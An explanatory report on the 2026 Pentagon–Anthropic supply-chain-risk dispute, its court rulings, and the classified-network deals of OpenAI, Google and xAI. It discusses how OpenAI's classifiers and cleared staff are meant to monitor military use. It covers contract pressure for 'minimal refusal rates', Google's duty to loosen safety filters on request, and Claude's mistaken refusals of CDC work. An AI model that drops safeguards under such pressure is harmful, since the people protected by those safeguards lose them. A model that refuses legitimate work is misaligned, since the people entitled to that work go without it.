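The National Security Agency reportedly deployed Mythos in April, after the exclusion had taken effect, even though the agency is part of the Defense Department. Civilian agencies could also exclude Anthropic later, because Section 4713 lets any agency head exclude a supplier after making the required findings.

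Contractors may have trouble keeping their military and civilian work apart. If an engineer uses Claude to write code for a commercial product that the company also sells to the Pentagon, the company has to work out whether the exclusion covers that code. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. If many contractors drop the products out of caution, Anthropic will lose much of the business that Lin's ruling was supposed to protect.

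### The rehearing petition and the government's appeal

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a short record, and full appeals courts rehear very few decisions, but a dissent and an unsettled question of law both improve Anthropic's chances. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote, and filing it did not lift the exclusion.

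The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Any appeal against Lin's August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit. If the two appeals courts disagreed about Anthropic's constitutional claims, the Supreme Court would have more reason to hear the case.

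### What a supplier can still refuse

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, objected to the September ruling in a statement the same day (Jones, 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*). A week later, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argued that the decision had widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors more uncertain. CCIA was not neutral, having joined a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern about the definition follows from the majority's reasoning. All the leading labs train their models to refuse some requests, so if trained refusals can make a supplier a risk, the department could make a similar case against any of them.

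The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, supported the department. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the department in April, before the ruling. The D.C. Circuit opinion lists 15 outside briefs for Anthropic. The number of briefs is weak evidence of who was right, and the majority accepted the central argument for the department, that elected leaders and their appointees should decide which military risks to take.

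One of the 15 briefs came from Alan Rozenshtein, although he had argued against letting a supplier veto military missions. One can consistently hold that the department should reject a supplier's restrictions but should not blacklist the supplier for proposing them. Lin's ruling preserves that distinction. The D.C. Circuit's ruling weakens it, because a company that refuses an essential term can now lose both its Defense Department contracts and any business with contractors that involves the department's work.

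Lin gave suppliers more protection when they criticise the government in public, but other courts do not have to follow a district court's judgment. Every challenge under Section 4713 must go to the D.C. Circuit, so the majority's interpretation will apply to every supplier that an agency excludes under that law, unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes the result.

The ruling also gives labs a reason to weaken trained refusals, the safeguards that work best on classified networks. The majority treated Claude's refusals as evidence of risk because they had stopped government users from doing something. A lab that wanted to avoid being excluded like Anthropic might supply a more compliant model and rely on written restrictions instead, if the department allowed any.

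Labs may also become less open about how they train their models. The majority relied on what Anthropic "admits" about building restrictions into Claude, and quoted Amodei's account of giving it an "identity, character, values, and personality". A company that published less would give the department less to quote. But its customers would also know less about what its model might refuse, which would make the department's worry about unpredictable models more reasonable.

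A supplier can still try to make exclusion harder to justify. It could give the department a list of tasks the model is likely to refuse, let the department test them before deployment, and agree in advance on exceptions for emergencies. Section 4713 requires the department to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and these steps would be obvious candidates. However, the department excluded Anthropic even though it already tested each new Claude model and Anthropic had offered to help it switch suppliers.

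A restriction would be safer if several leading labs insisted on it, because the department could not exclude them all and still get the newest models. Anthropic did not have that protection in February.

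## OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Defense Department's classified networks. Hours earlier, Hegseth had announced that he was blacklisting Anthropic after a dispute over bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the department agreed with both principles and that "we put them into our agreement", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). He later called the deal "definitely rushed". Trump announced airstrikes on Iran less than a day after Altman's post, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*, so the terms would apply to a military at war.

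The deal amended the prototype contract that OpenAI had signed in June 2025. It is separate from OpenAI's unclassified work, such as the ChatGPT product that the department approved after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, August 2026).

Neither side has released the full contract. The main public account is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28 and updated on March 2. It quotes several clauses and explains how OpenAI expects to prevent forbidden uses.

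### How the safeguards are supposed to work

OpenAI named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. It said it would enforce them through its choice of where the models run, its own safety software, cleared staff and the contract, in addition to existing law.

The agreement covers only models that run in the cloud, not on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as the one inside a drone. A drone that loses its radio link cannot reach a model in a data centre, so OpenAI argues that this deployment could not power a fully autonomous weapon. Running the models in the cloud also lets OpenAI put other software between the user and the model.

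That software is part of what OpenAI calls its safety stack, and the company says it keeps "full discretion" over that stack. It promised not to supply models with their "guardrails off" or without safety training. It also said it would run and update classifiers, and that the design would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. If this works as described, OpenAI can detect and stop misuse in a way that Anthropic could not with Claude Gov.

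Monitoring use with classifiers is much harder on a classified network than on OpenAI's own servers. The classifier has to run inside the network, where it can read the prompts, and someone with a clearance has to read its alerts and have the authority to act on them. OpenAI also has to get each improved version of the classifier into the network. On the commercial service, engineers can study flagged conversations to find out what a classifier missed, but most of them may not see conversations on the classified network. OpenAI has not explained publicly who receives the alerts or how quickly it can install an update.

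OpenAI therefore also relies on cleared safety researchers "in the loop" and cleared engineers who work with the military. Without them, nobody at the company could investigate an alert that involved secret material.

OpenAI said it could end the contract if the department broke the terms, though it did not expect this to happen. But it would depend on the classifiers and the cleared staff to detect a violation first. Ending the contract might also harm OpenAI, given what the department had just done to Anthropic for refusing its terms.

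### The clauses OpenAI published

The main clause allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the permission Anthropic refused to give. Use must also be consistent with "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could perhaps appeal to those protocols if it thought a lawful use was reckless. But the clause does not name the protocols, and the military decides what its operations require.

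For intelligence work, the text published on February 28 requires the department to obey the law when it handles private information, including the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, two intelligence statutes and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence. It also bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities".

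This adds very little to existing law. Almost any official programme has some rules, so the department could argue that its monitoring is not "unconstrained". The listed laws have also allowed surveillance on a very large scale. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) points out that Executive Order 12333 was the basis for programmes that collected data on millions of people. The government also collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a provision of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

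After a public backlash, Altman approached Under Secretary Michael, Axios reported. On March 2, OpenAI published an addendum that bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". According to the addendum, the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

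The addendum is a real improvement. It omits the word "mass", so on paper it protects even a single American, which is more than Anthropic had demanded. It also expressly covers purchased data, one of Anthropic's main worries.

But the ban begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean either that the ban agrees with the law or that it prohibits only what the law already prohibits. The mention of purchased data supports the first, broader reading, because buying such data is generally treated as legal, and there would be little point in mentioning it if the ban covered only illegal surveillance. A department lawyer could still cite the opening words to support the narrower reading.

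It is also uncertain whether the parties signed exactly these words. They had not signed them when Axios reported the change on March 3. The classified-network amendment that The Intercept later obtained is dated February 27, so it doesn't show whether they signed them afterward.

OpenAI also said that the department would have to keep to current surveillance and weapons standards even if the laws or policies changed, because the contract refers to them "as they exist today". The published text supports this only in part. It specifies the January 25, 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, but elsewhere refers to "applicable law", "applicable DoD directives" and "Department policy" without fixing a version. The names of the two intelligence statutes include the years 1947 and 1978, but Congress has amended both many times since. Unless another part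 of the contract freezes the rules, the department could argue that "applicable" means applicable at the time of use. This became a practical concern in June, when the president ordered an update of Directive 3000.09.

### An example: purchased location data

Suppose a military command buys location records from a data broker, which gathered them from apps on millions of phones, some of them owned by Americans. An analyst asks an OpenAI model to help interpret the records.

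Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that US law does not prohibit the government from buying such data and having AI analyse it, even if this amounts to mass surveillance. According to Laperruque, who also works at the center but was writing in his personal capacity, no independent court has ruled on these purchases. The executive branch has not published its reasons for thinking that they comply with the Fourth Amendment, even though the Supreme Court held in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant. In practice, the government treats the purchases as lawful because its own lawyers have concluded that they are.

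The February clauses would probably allow the analysis if the command had a foreign intelligence purpose and some rules for handling the data. Whether the March addendum allows it depends on what the analyst asks.

| Request to the model | Deciding words | Probable result under the addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Show where a particular American went last month | "deliberate tracking" | Prohibited |
| List every phone that visited a foreign arms dealer's office, including some that belong to Americans | "intentionally", "deliberate" | Allowed |
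| Profile the Americans whose phones were at a protest, using data the command already holds | "surveillance", "monitoring", "use" | Prohibited on an ordinary reading, but open to dispute |
| Track a foreign student in Texas | "U.S. persons and nationals" | Outside the ban |

The arms dealer request shows how much "intentionally" matters. Intelligence agencies distinguish between people they target and people whose data they pick up "incidentally". An agency may know in advance that its incidental collection will include a great deal of data on Americans. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If just 1 percent of them were American, the command obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberate" tracking. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military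 AI told The Intercept that the word was a "get out of jail free card".

It is reasonable for the contract's ban to depend on intent, because banning every unintended contact with Americans' data would make much foreign intelligence work impossible. But the contract could also have required the analyst to delete or mask Americans' records once they turned up, and the published text contains no such requirement.

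The protest request raises a different problem, because the government has long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting information, not searching a database it already has. Laperruque explains that it has used this distinction to defend warrantless searches for Americans' communications. The addendum makes that argument harder because it also covers the "use" of purchased data, but OpenAI has not published definitions of "tracking" or "monitoring". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider it surveillance for a model to build dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but readers can easily check his point about the missing definitions against the text.

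OpenAI's classifiers might not be much help in these cases, because whether there is a violation depends on the phone owner's nationality and the analyst's intention. A table of coordinates and device numbers may be enough for a classifier to detect that a phone is in Texas, but usually not whether its owner is American or why the analyst wants to know. A cleared employee who knew the purpose of the task would have a better chance of noticing a violation.

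OpenAI may also not have understood the practice it was trying to restrict. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security work, was asked on X whether the contract would let the Pentagon obtain or analyse commercial data at scale. She replied, "The Pentagon has no legal authority to do this." But The Intercept cited a declassified 2022 report in which the intelligence director's office described purchases of such data, including by the Defense Department. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency was found to have bought access to Americans' location data without a warrant, and the Pentagon said the agency's lawyers had approved.

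Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who had argued against a supplier's veto, gave The Intercept two possible explanations for OpenAI's public statements. The company might know that its red lines were "fake" and want favourable publicity, or it might understand the contract differently from the department. Mulligan's mistake fits the second explanation better. The addendum reduced the risk of such a misunderstanding by explicitly mentioning purchased data.

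### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

OpenAI said in the March update that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services under this agreement. This would exclude some of the most likely users of purchased data, but the clauses that OpenAI quoted do not contain the promise. Rozenshtein said that a real restriction would be in the contract, not in a tweet. Carson did not believe that the contract contained one, because it would keep OpenAI's tools from agencies that were analysing intelligence for the war in Iran.

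Even a binding exclusion would leave gaps. Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer app's data, is not an intelligence agency. Neither is US Cyber Command, which Poulson found had a contract with OpenAI and whose commander has traditionally also led the NSA. Laperruque asked whether intelligence staff could use the models in a joint task force, or have another part of the department run a task for them.

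The exclusion may also be temporary. OpenAI wrote that serving the agencies would take a "new agreement", while Altman said it would take a "follow-on modification", which sounds easier to arrange. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", but she didn't specify the safeguards.

### Autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions

OpenAI's red line on weapons is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. The contract is narrower. It bars the department from letting the system "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause prohibits nothing if no rule requires human control of a particular weapon. The clause also cites Directive 3000.09 for the requirement that the department rigorously test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems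 before deployment, which limits how the department may use such systems but does not ban them.

A commander might want a model to choose targets for a group of drones from their video. If the model had to run on the drones themselves, the cloud-only limit would prevent this, whatever the law allows. If the drones stayed connected to a data centre, the model could choose targets from there, and whether that was allowed would depend on whether any rule required a person to control the attack. The limit is useful, but it does not justify OpenAI's statement that it is "confident that this cannot happen", because for drones with a reliable connection the protection comes from the safety stack and the department's own rules.

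If a person approves each target, the model is not acting "independently", however brief the check. Laperruque warned about such brief checks, citing Lavender, an Israeli system whose staff spent less than a minute reviewing each target. One staff member described his role as only "a stamp of approval". Anthropic's narrow ban would not have prevented such brief checks either.

The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same limitation as the weapons clause, because it covers only decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker". If the law lets an agency automate a decision about someone's benefits or movements, the published clause does not forbid it, although OpenAI's red line appears to.

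### The redacted "System Oversight" section

None of the clauses that OpenAI published mentions its safety stack, the cloud-only limit or its cleared staff. OpenAI presents these as its advantage over other labs, but without the wording, readers cannot know what the department agreed to about them.

The February 27 amendment provides for OpenAI to place engineers inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. It also contains a section called "System Oversight", but all of that section's text is redacted in the copy The Intercept received.

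The heading alone doesn't show what the section covers. It might give OpenAI the right to run classifiers, see alerts and block requests, or it might describe how the department supervises OpenAI's system or how the two sides settle disagreements.

OpenAI and the department would probably disagree if a classifier blocked a request that the department considered lawful. The department could cite its permission to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and OpenAI could cite its "full discretion" over the safety stack. Altman told employees on March 3 that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cited. He may have meant only that the department makes military decisions, which Amodei had also accepted. If he meant that Hegseth could overrule a safeguard, OpenAI's control of its safety stack would be much weaker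 than the company claimed.

The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it received about Google and xAI, but these were earlier paperwork. It was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network agreements, so this difference does not show that OpenAI negotiated better protection.

Public spending data do not help either. HigherGov shows a later end date for OpenAI's agreement and a one-dollar rise in its listed value.

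### "Minimal refusal rates"

The released papers include a version of OpenAI's contract, labelled "P00003", under which OpenAI was to test and improve "OpenAI Mission Models" on a range of national-security problems. The Intercept reported in September that the document defines these models as "designed for national security use cases" and having "minimal refusal rates". The document does not specify the problems or the kinds of request that the models should stop refusing.

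According to a separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, OpenAI agreed to a version with the same number. If the released text is the version they signed, OpenAI promised the military a model that rarely refuses, three weeks before it announced the classified deal.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans denied this, saying the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said that the released document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the department had agreed to remove it before the two sides signed.

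The government took longer to settle on that explanation. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate.

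Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Under Secretary Michael, then suggested the document might be a draft, but was not sure what it was or why officials had released it. He promised a full explanation and offered to look into providing the correct version, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The department's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

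Bliss's statement would be true even if the parties had signed an agreement containing the phrase on February 6 and replaced the phrase on February 27. Evans contradicts that, because he said OpenAI never agreed to the phrase. The most innocent explanation is that officials released a draft with the same number as the final version and the lawyer confirmed it without checking. That is plausible, but the two sides could easily prove it by publishing the signed page. The matter had not been publicly resolved by early December 2026.

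Even if OpenAI rejected the phrase, it may have agreed to build something similar. The February 27 amendment has the same heading about refining "OpenAI Mission Models", but the text beneath it is redacted. In September, Vincent reported that the department was beginning to deploy "military-tuned" models widely. It is unclear from that description how often those models refuse requests or whether OpenAI made them.

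Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". The department may instead have wanted only fewer mistaken refusals, like those the CDC had encountered with Claude. The phrase fits either reading. A contract meant only to reduce mistaken refusals could have included a measure of how often the model refused legitimate requests and a list of requests it must still decline.

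OpenAI's public promises also allow it to supply a more compliant model. The company said it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work, and that it would not supply a model without safety training. But a model with safety training could still refuse much less than the commercial version, and classifiers could block some of what it no longer refused. Whether that would be safe depends on which requests the classifiers blocked.

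### OpenAI's comparison with its rivals

OpenAI said that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It said other labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's approach as "safety theater". Each was commenting on a competitor, but readers can check part of OpenAI's accusation against the court record on Claude.

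The charge is largely fair on enforcement, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its policy for the Defense Department. Anthropic had also trained Claude Gov to refuse less, but the model kept some of the commercial version's protections.

OpenAI's comparison was less fair about the rules. Anthropic's two bans applied even to lawful uses. OpenAI's weapons clause depends on existing law and policy, as did its original surveillance clause. Before the addendum, OpenAI's rules were therefore weaker than Anthropic's, although it offered better means of enforcement. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) also described Anthropic's terms as stricter. The addendum narrowed the difference on surveillance but not on weapons.

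The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) argued that red lines matter only if "enforceable technical and contractual safeguards" support them. By that standard, Anthropic lacked the technical safeguards. OpenAI may have both kinds, but the evidence for its technical safeguards is its own description. The public evidence therefore does not establish either the charge of "safety theater" or OpenAI's claim to have the best-protected agreement.

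It is puzzling that the department accepted these terms, because it had told Anthropic that no supplier could hold a veto. A company that can block requests as they arrive has something much closer to a veto than Anthropic ever had. Laperruque raised the same question about the red lines. The department may have been satisfied because the contract's wording followed the law, or it may have trusted OpenAI to use its safeguards sparingly. OpenAI's control may also be narrower than its public account suggests.

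Rozenshtein told The Intercept, "There is nothing OpenAI can do to clarify this except release the contract." Mulligan had promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the terms, but when a user on X later pressed her, she replied that she did not agree that she was "obligated to share contract language". OpenAI may not have had the authority to publish everything, since parts of the contract may reveal military plans. But it had already published the clauses it thought would reassure people, so it could presumably have asked to publish those on its safety stack.

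Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, objected more broadly that "regulation by contract" may be a poor way to govern surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the university's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). OpenAI's agreement illustrates the problem because a few people wrote the addendum within days, the public could not read the rest of the contract, and the rules apply only to OpenAI's models.

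OpenAI said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI lab and to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic. It also said it opposed calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. It agreed to join a working group of labs, cloud companies and officials that the department planned to convene. On May 1 the department announced classified-network agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, for "lawful operational use", according to MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026). The phrase does not show whether the other companies received the same safeguards as OpenAI.

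Since the D.C. Circuit counted Claude's refusals against Anthropic in September, it has become riskier for OpenAI to use its own safeguards. If an OpenAI classifier stopped a lawful military task, the department could make the same argument about OpenAI and add that the company had interrupted work already under way.

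## Google, xAI and the replacement of Claude on military networks

Elon Musk's company xAI was the first of Anthropic's competitors to agree to classified work on the Defense Department's terms. OpenAI agreed a few days later, and Google followed in April 2026. By October, other companies' models had reportedly replaced Claude throughout the department. A supplier has little power to insist on safety restrictions if the customer can switch this easily to a similar model.

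### xAI accepts the clause first

On February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, a defense official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement to put its model, Grok, on classified systems. According to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was resisting. Until then, Claude had been the only model on the systems the military uses for its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations. Hegseth therefore had a signed agreement for one alternative to Claude when he met Amodei, though his staff probably couldn't use Grok yet.

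Almost nothing else about xAI's terms is public. In September, the company did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contracts. The public record does not show who may change Grok's safety settings on a classified network, or whether xAI can see how the military uses the model.

### Google agrees to adjust its safety settings

Google extended its existing Pentagon contract to classified networks on April 27, according to Tom's Hardware. The Information first reported the terms, citing one person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The agreement lets the department use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". A source confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios that week. Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security,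 according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Its leaders proceeded although nearly 600 employees had signed a letter opposing the deal, Fortune (2026) reported.

The contract reportedly states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight and control. But it gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. If the department's lawyers decide a use is legal, Google can object but apparently cannot stop it.

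The most unusual term in Google's contract requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it has "full discretion" over its safeguards. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) therefore described Google's contract as more permissive than OpenAI's.

If Gemini's filter blocked a military doctor's questions about nerve agents, the department would have good reason to ask Google to loosen it for that work, much as the CDC needed fewer refusals from Claude. But the department could use the same clause to ask for a looser filter on profiling Americans from purchased data, and the reported terms do not give Google grounds to refuse. Google would at least learn from the request what kind of task the filter was blocking, which Anthropic could not learn from Claude Gov's hidden risk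 scores. The reported clause covers settings and filters, so it is unclear whether the department can also ask Google to retrain Gemini to refuse less.

| | xAI | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Confirmed February 23, 2026 | February 27, 2026 | April 27, 2026 |
| Permitted use | "All lawful use" | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Unknown | Clauses largely tied to existing law, plus an addendum on surveillance | Reported wording against both, without a veto |
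| Control of safety settings | Unknown | OpenAI says it has full discretion | Google must help change them on request |
| Main public evidence | An official's confirmation | Clauses that OpenAI published | Press reports of the contract |

The documents The Intercept obtained about xAI and Google contain no "System Oversight" section like OpenAI's, but they do not include either company's contract for classified networks.

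Google had also turned down some military work that year. After an internal ethics review, it withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, Bloomberg reported. In what appears to be the same contest, OpenAI offered only to translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and xAI was the only frontier lab to bid without such limits, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The Pentagon still signed a classified deal with Google two months later. It seems to have tolerated Google declining a project, whereas it punished Anthropic for limiting how the military could use a model it already had.

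### Eight companies and one senator's questions

On May 1 the department announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the version now on its website, names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it had absorbed xAI. Some reports counted seven companies because the first version, which MLex summarised, did not mention Oracle.

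The department said this range of eight suppliers would prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one company that is expensive to leave. In practice, its choice of leading models to replace Claude was mostly between OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's. Of the other five companies, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run clouds that host other companies' models. Nvidia mainly makes chips, although it also publishes models called Nemotron. Reflection, a startup, had not publicly released a model by July.

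The announcement covers networks at Impact Level 6 and "Impact Level 7", the latter presumably meaning those above Secret. It does not mention surveillance, autonomous weapons or who controls the safeguards.

Senator Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Hegseth about these omissions in a July 6 letter (Warren, 2026). She requested the full terms of all eight agreements and asked whether they were identical. She also asked whether the department had offered any company narrower terms that it had not offered Anthropic. If it had, its claim that no supplier could set limits would be much weaker. She also asked about changes to OpenAI's wording since February and differences between xAI's February agreement and the May ones.

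Warren is a committed opponent of the administration, and her letter calls the war in Iran illegal. But most of her questions are factual, and the contracts would answer them. She also asked what tests the department runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models. The May announcement cited how many people used GenAI.mil, which doesn't measure accuracy.

She wanted a reply by July 20, unclassified as far as possible. If Hegseth replied, he doesn't appear to have made the contracts public, since The Intercept was still trying to get Google's and xAI's through its lawsuit in September.

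### Moving classified work off Claude

On March 5, the department's chief information officer issued a memorandum ordering the removal of Anthropic's products. It gave every part of the department 180 days, until about September 1, to remove them from "all DoW systems and networks", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The memorandum also applied the ban to contractors' work for the department. The court's later rulings in Anthropic's favour did not stop the migration, because they left the department free to change suppliers.

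The biggest task was Maven, the Palantir system used for targeting and intelligence. Mathews (2026) reported that the department used Claude mainly through Palantir. In March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic's and would probably work with other models in future, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

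A model that replaces Claude in a system like Maven needs security approval for each network. Developers then have to rework the instructions they wrote for Claude and retest the results, because another model may respond differently to the same words. The department was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

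On September 10, Under Secretary Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved. He said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reported the 90% figure as Michael's rough estimate, and it could refer to systems, users or the amount of work.

The migration seems to have finished around the start of October. On October 5, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Prensa Libre also published the story, as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story, reports that the department had planned to finish by the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of so many systems. On October 11, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS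 that Claude had "already been replaced", with no operational impact.

Sankar has a commercial interest in that answer. He said in the same interview that the ability to choose and switch models was driving Palantir's growth (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael, who had led the fight with Anthropic, also had reason to present the change as a success. He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. That comparison may be unfair to Claude, because the department had little reason to install new Claude models while it was removing the old ones. Neither man gave error rates or other measurements, so the claim that the switch did no harm rests on their statements alone.

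### GenAI.mil and unclassified work

GenAI.mil, the department's separate unclassified platform, handles information only up to Impact Level 5. It launched with only Google's Gemini, and the dispute with Anthropic ended a plan to add Claude alongside ChatGPT and Grok. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that newer Gemini models arrived in April 2026.

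Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok became available on August 31. OpenAI had agreed in February to join the platform, so ChatGPT took more than six months to reach users, even for unclassified work. The military version is meant for planning, policy, logistics and administrative tasks such as filling out travel forms.

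The department said in May that over 1.3 million people had used the platform in its first five months and had deployed hundreds of thousands of "agents", which carry out multi-step tasks. One official was much less positive in September, telling Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of connections to email and other software, and complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, though the department and the official may mean different things by "agents". The complaint was mostly about the tools around the model, so it is weak evidence that Claude itself was better than its replacements.

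Each model needs separate approval for classified networks, so the presence of three companies' models on GenAI.mil does not show that the department had three replacements for Claude on those networks. A company's presence on the platform is also weak evidence of its red lines. Axios noted in February that the "all lawful use" requirement was hardly relevant to unclassified work, because people rarely plan airstrikes on unclassified networks.

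### The bargaining power of a replaceable supplier

A customer that loses a supplier loses the product's advantage over the next-best one and also pays the cost of switching. A rational customer would accept a restriction only if it costs less than that total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude is worth 100 to the department, the next-best model is worth 95 and switching costs 20. Losing Claude would then cost 25, so the department should accept any restriction that costs less. If several models of similar quality are already running side by side, switching might cost only 1. The limit would then be 6, and a company would have much less power to insist on restrictions.

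Hegseth told Amodei in February that he "had many other vendors to choose from". Warren's letter cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. On this view, each new supplier made it easier for the department to cope with the next refusal.

The argument explains the events of February less well. Claude was then the only model in classified use, so switching was difficult, and Michael did not identify any mission that Anthropic's restrictions had blocked. If the department was simply comparing the disadvantages of each choice, it should have accepted the two bans, at least until it had a replacement.

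The department probably refused because more than one contract was at stake. Michael wanted to give all the labs "the same exact terms", so if the department made a concession to Anthropic, it might have had to make the same one to everyone else. Even a small chance of the failure in battle that he feared could outweigh months of inconvenience. The department also objected to a supplier's veto partly on principle.

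Competition also explains only part of the cost to Anthropic. Anthropic's forecast losses far exceeded the value of its Pentagon agreement, because the government's measures, as first announced, also threatened its business with defence contractors and other agencies. An ordinary customer switching suppliers could not have caused most of those losses. In October, Vincent reported, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling for the department and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

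### How hard Claude was to replace

Michael himself gave the best evidence that Claude was hard to replace in early 2026. He said it had become "deeply embedded" in the department, and Ma reported that he explained this by saying other labs had been less aggressive about sending engineers to work inside customers' organisations. These forward-deployed engineers learn how an office works and build the model into its software. A competitor with an equally good model would still need time to catch up, which helps explain why the migration took about seven months.

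But Anthropic could not turn this dependence into much bargaining power. It could not threaten to cut off service, as a company that provides its model over the internet can, because it had no way to switch off Claude on military networks. The department could keep using the copies it had, including in the war with Iran, while it prepared their replacements. Anthropic's main leverage was over future models, which the department had decided to do without.

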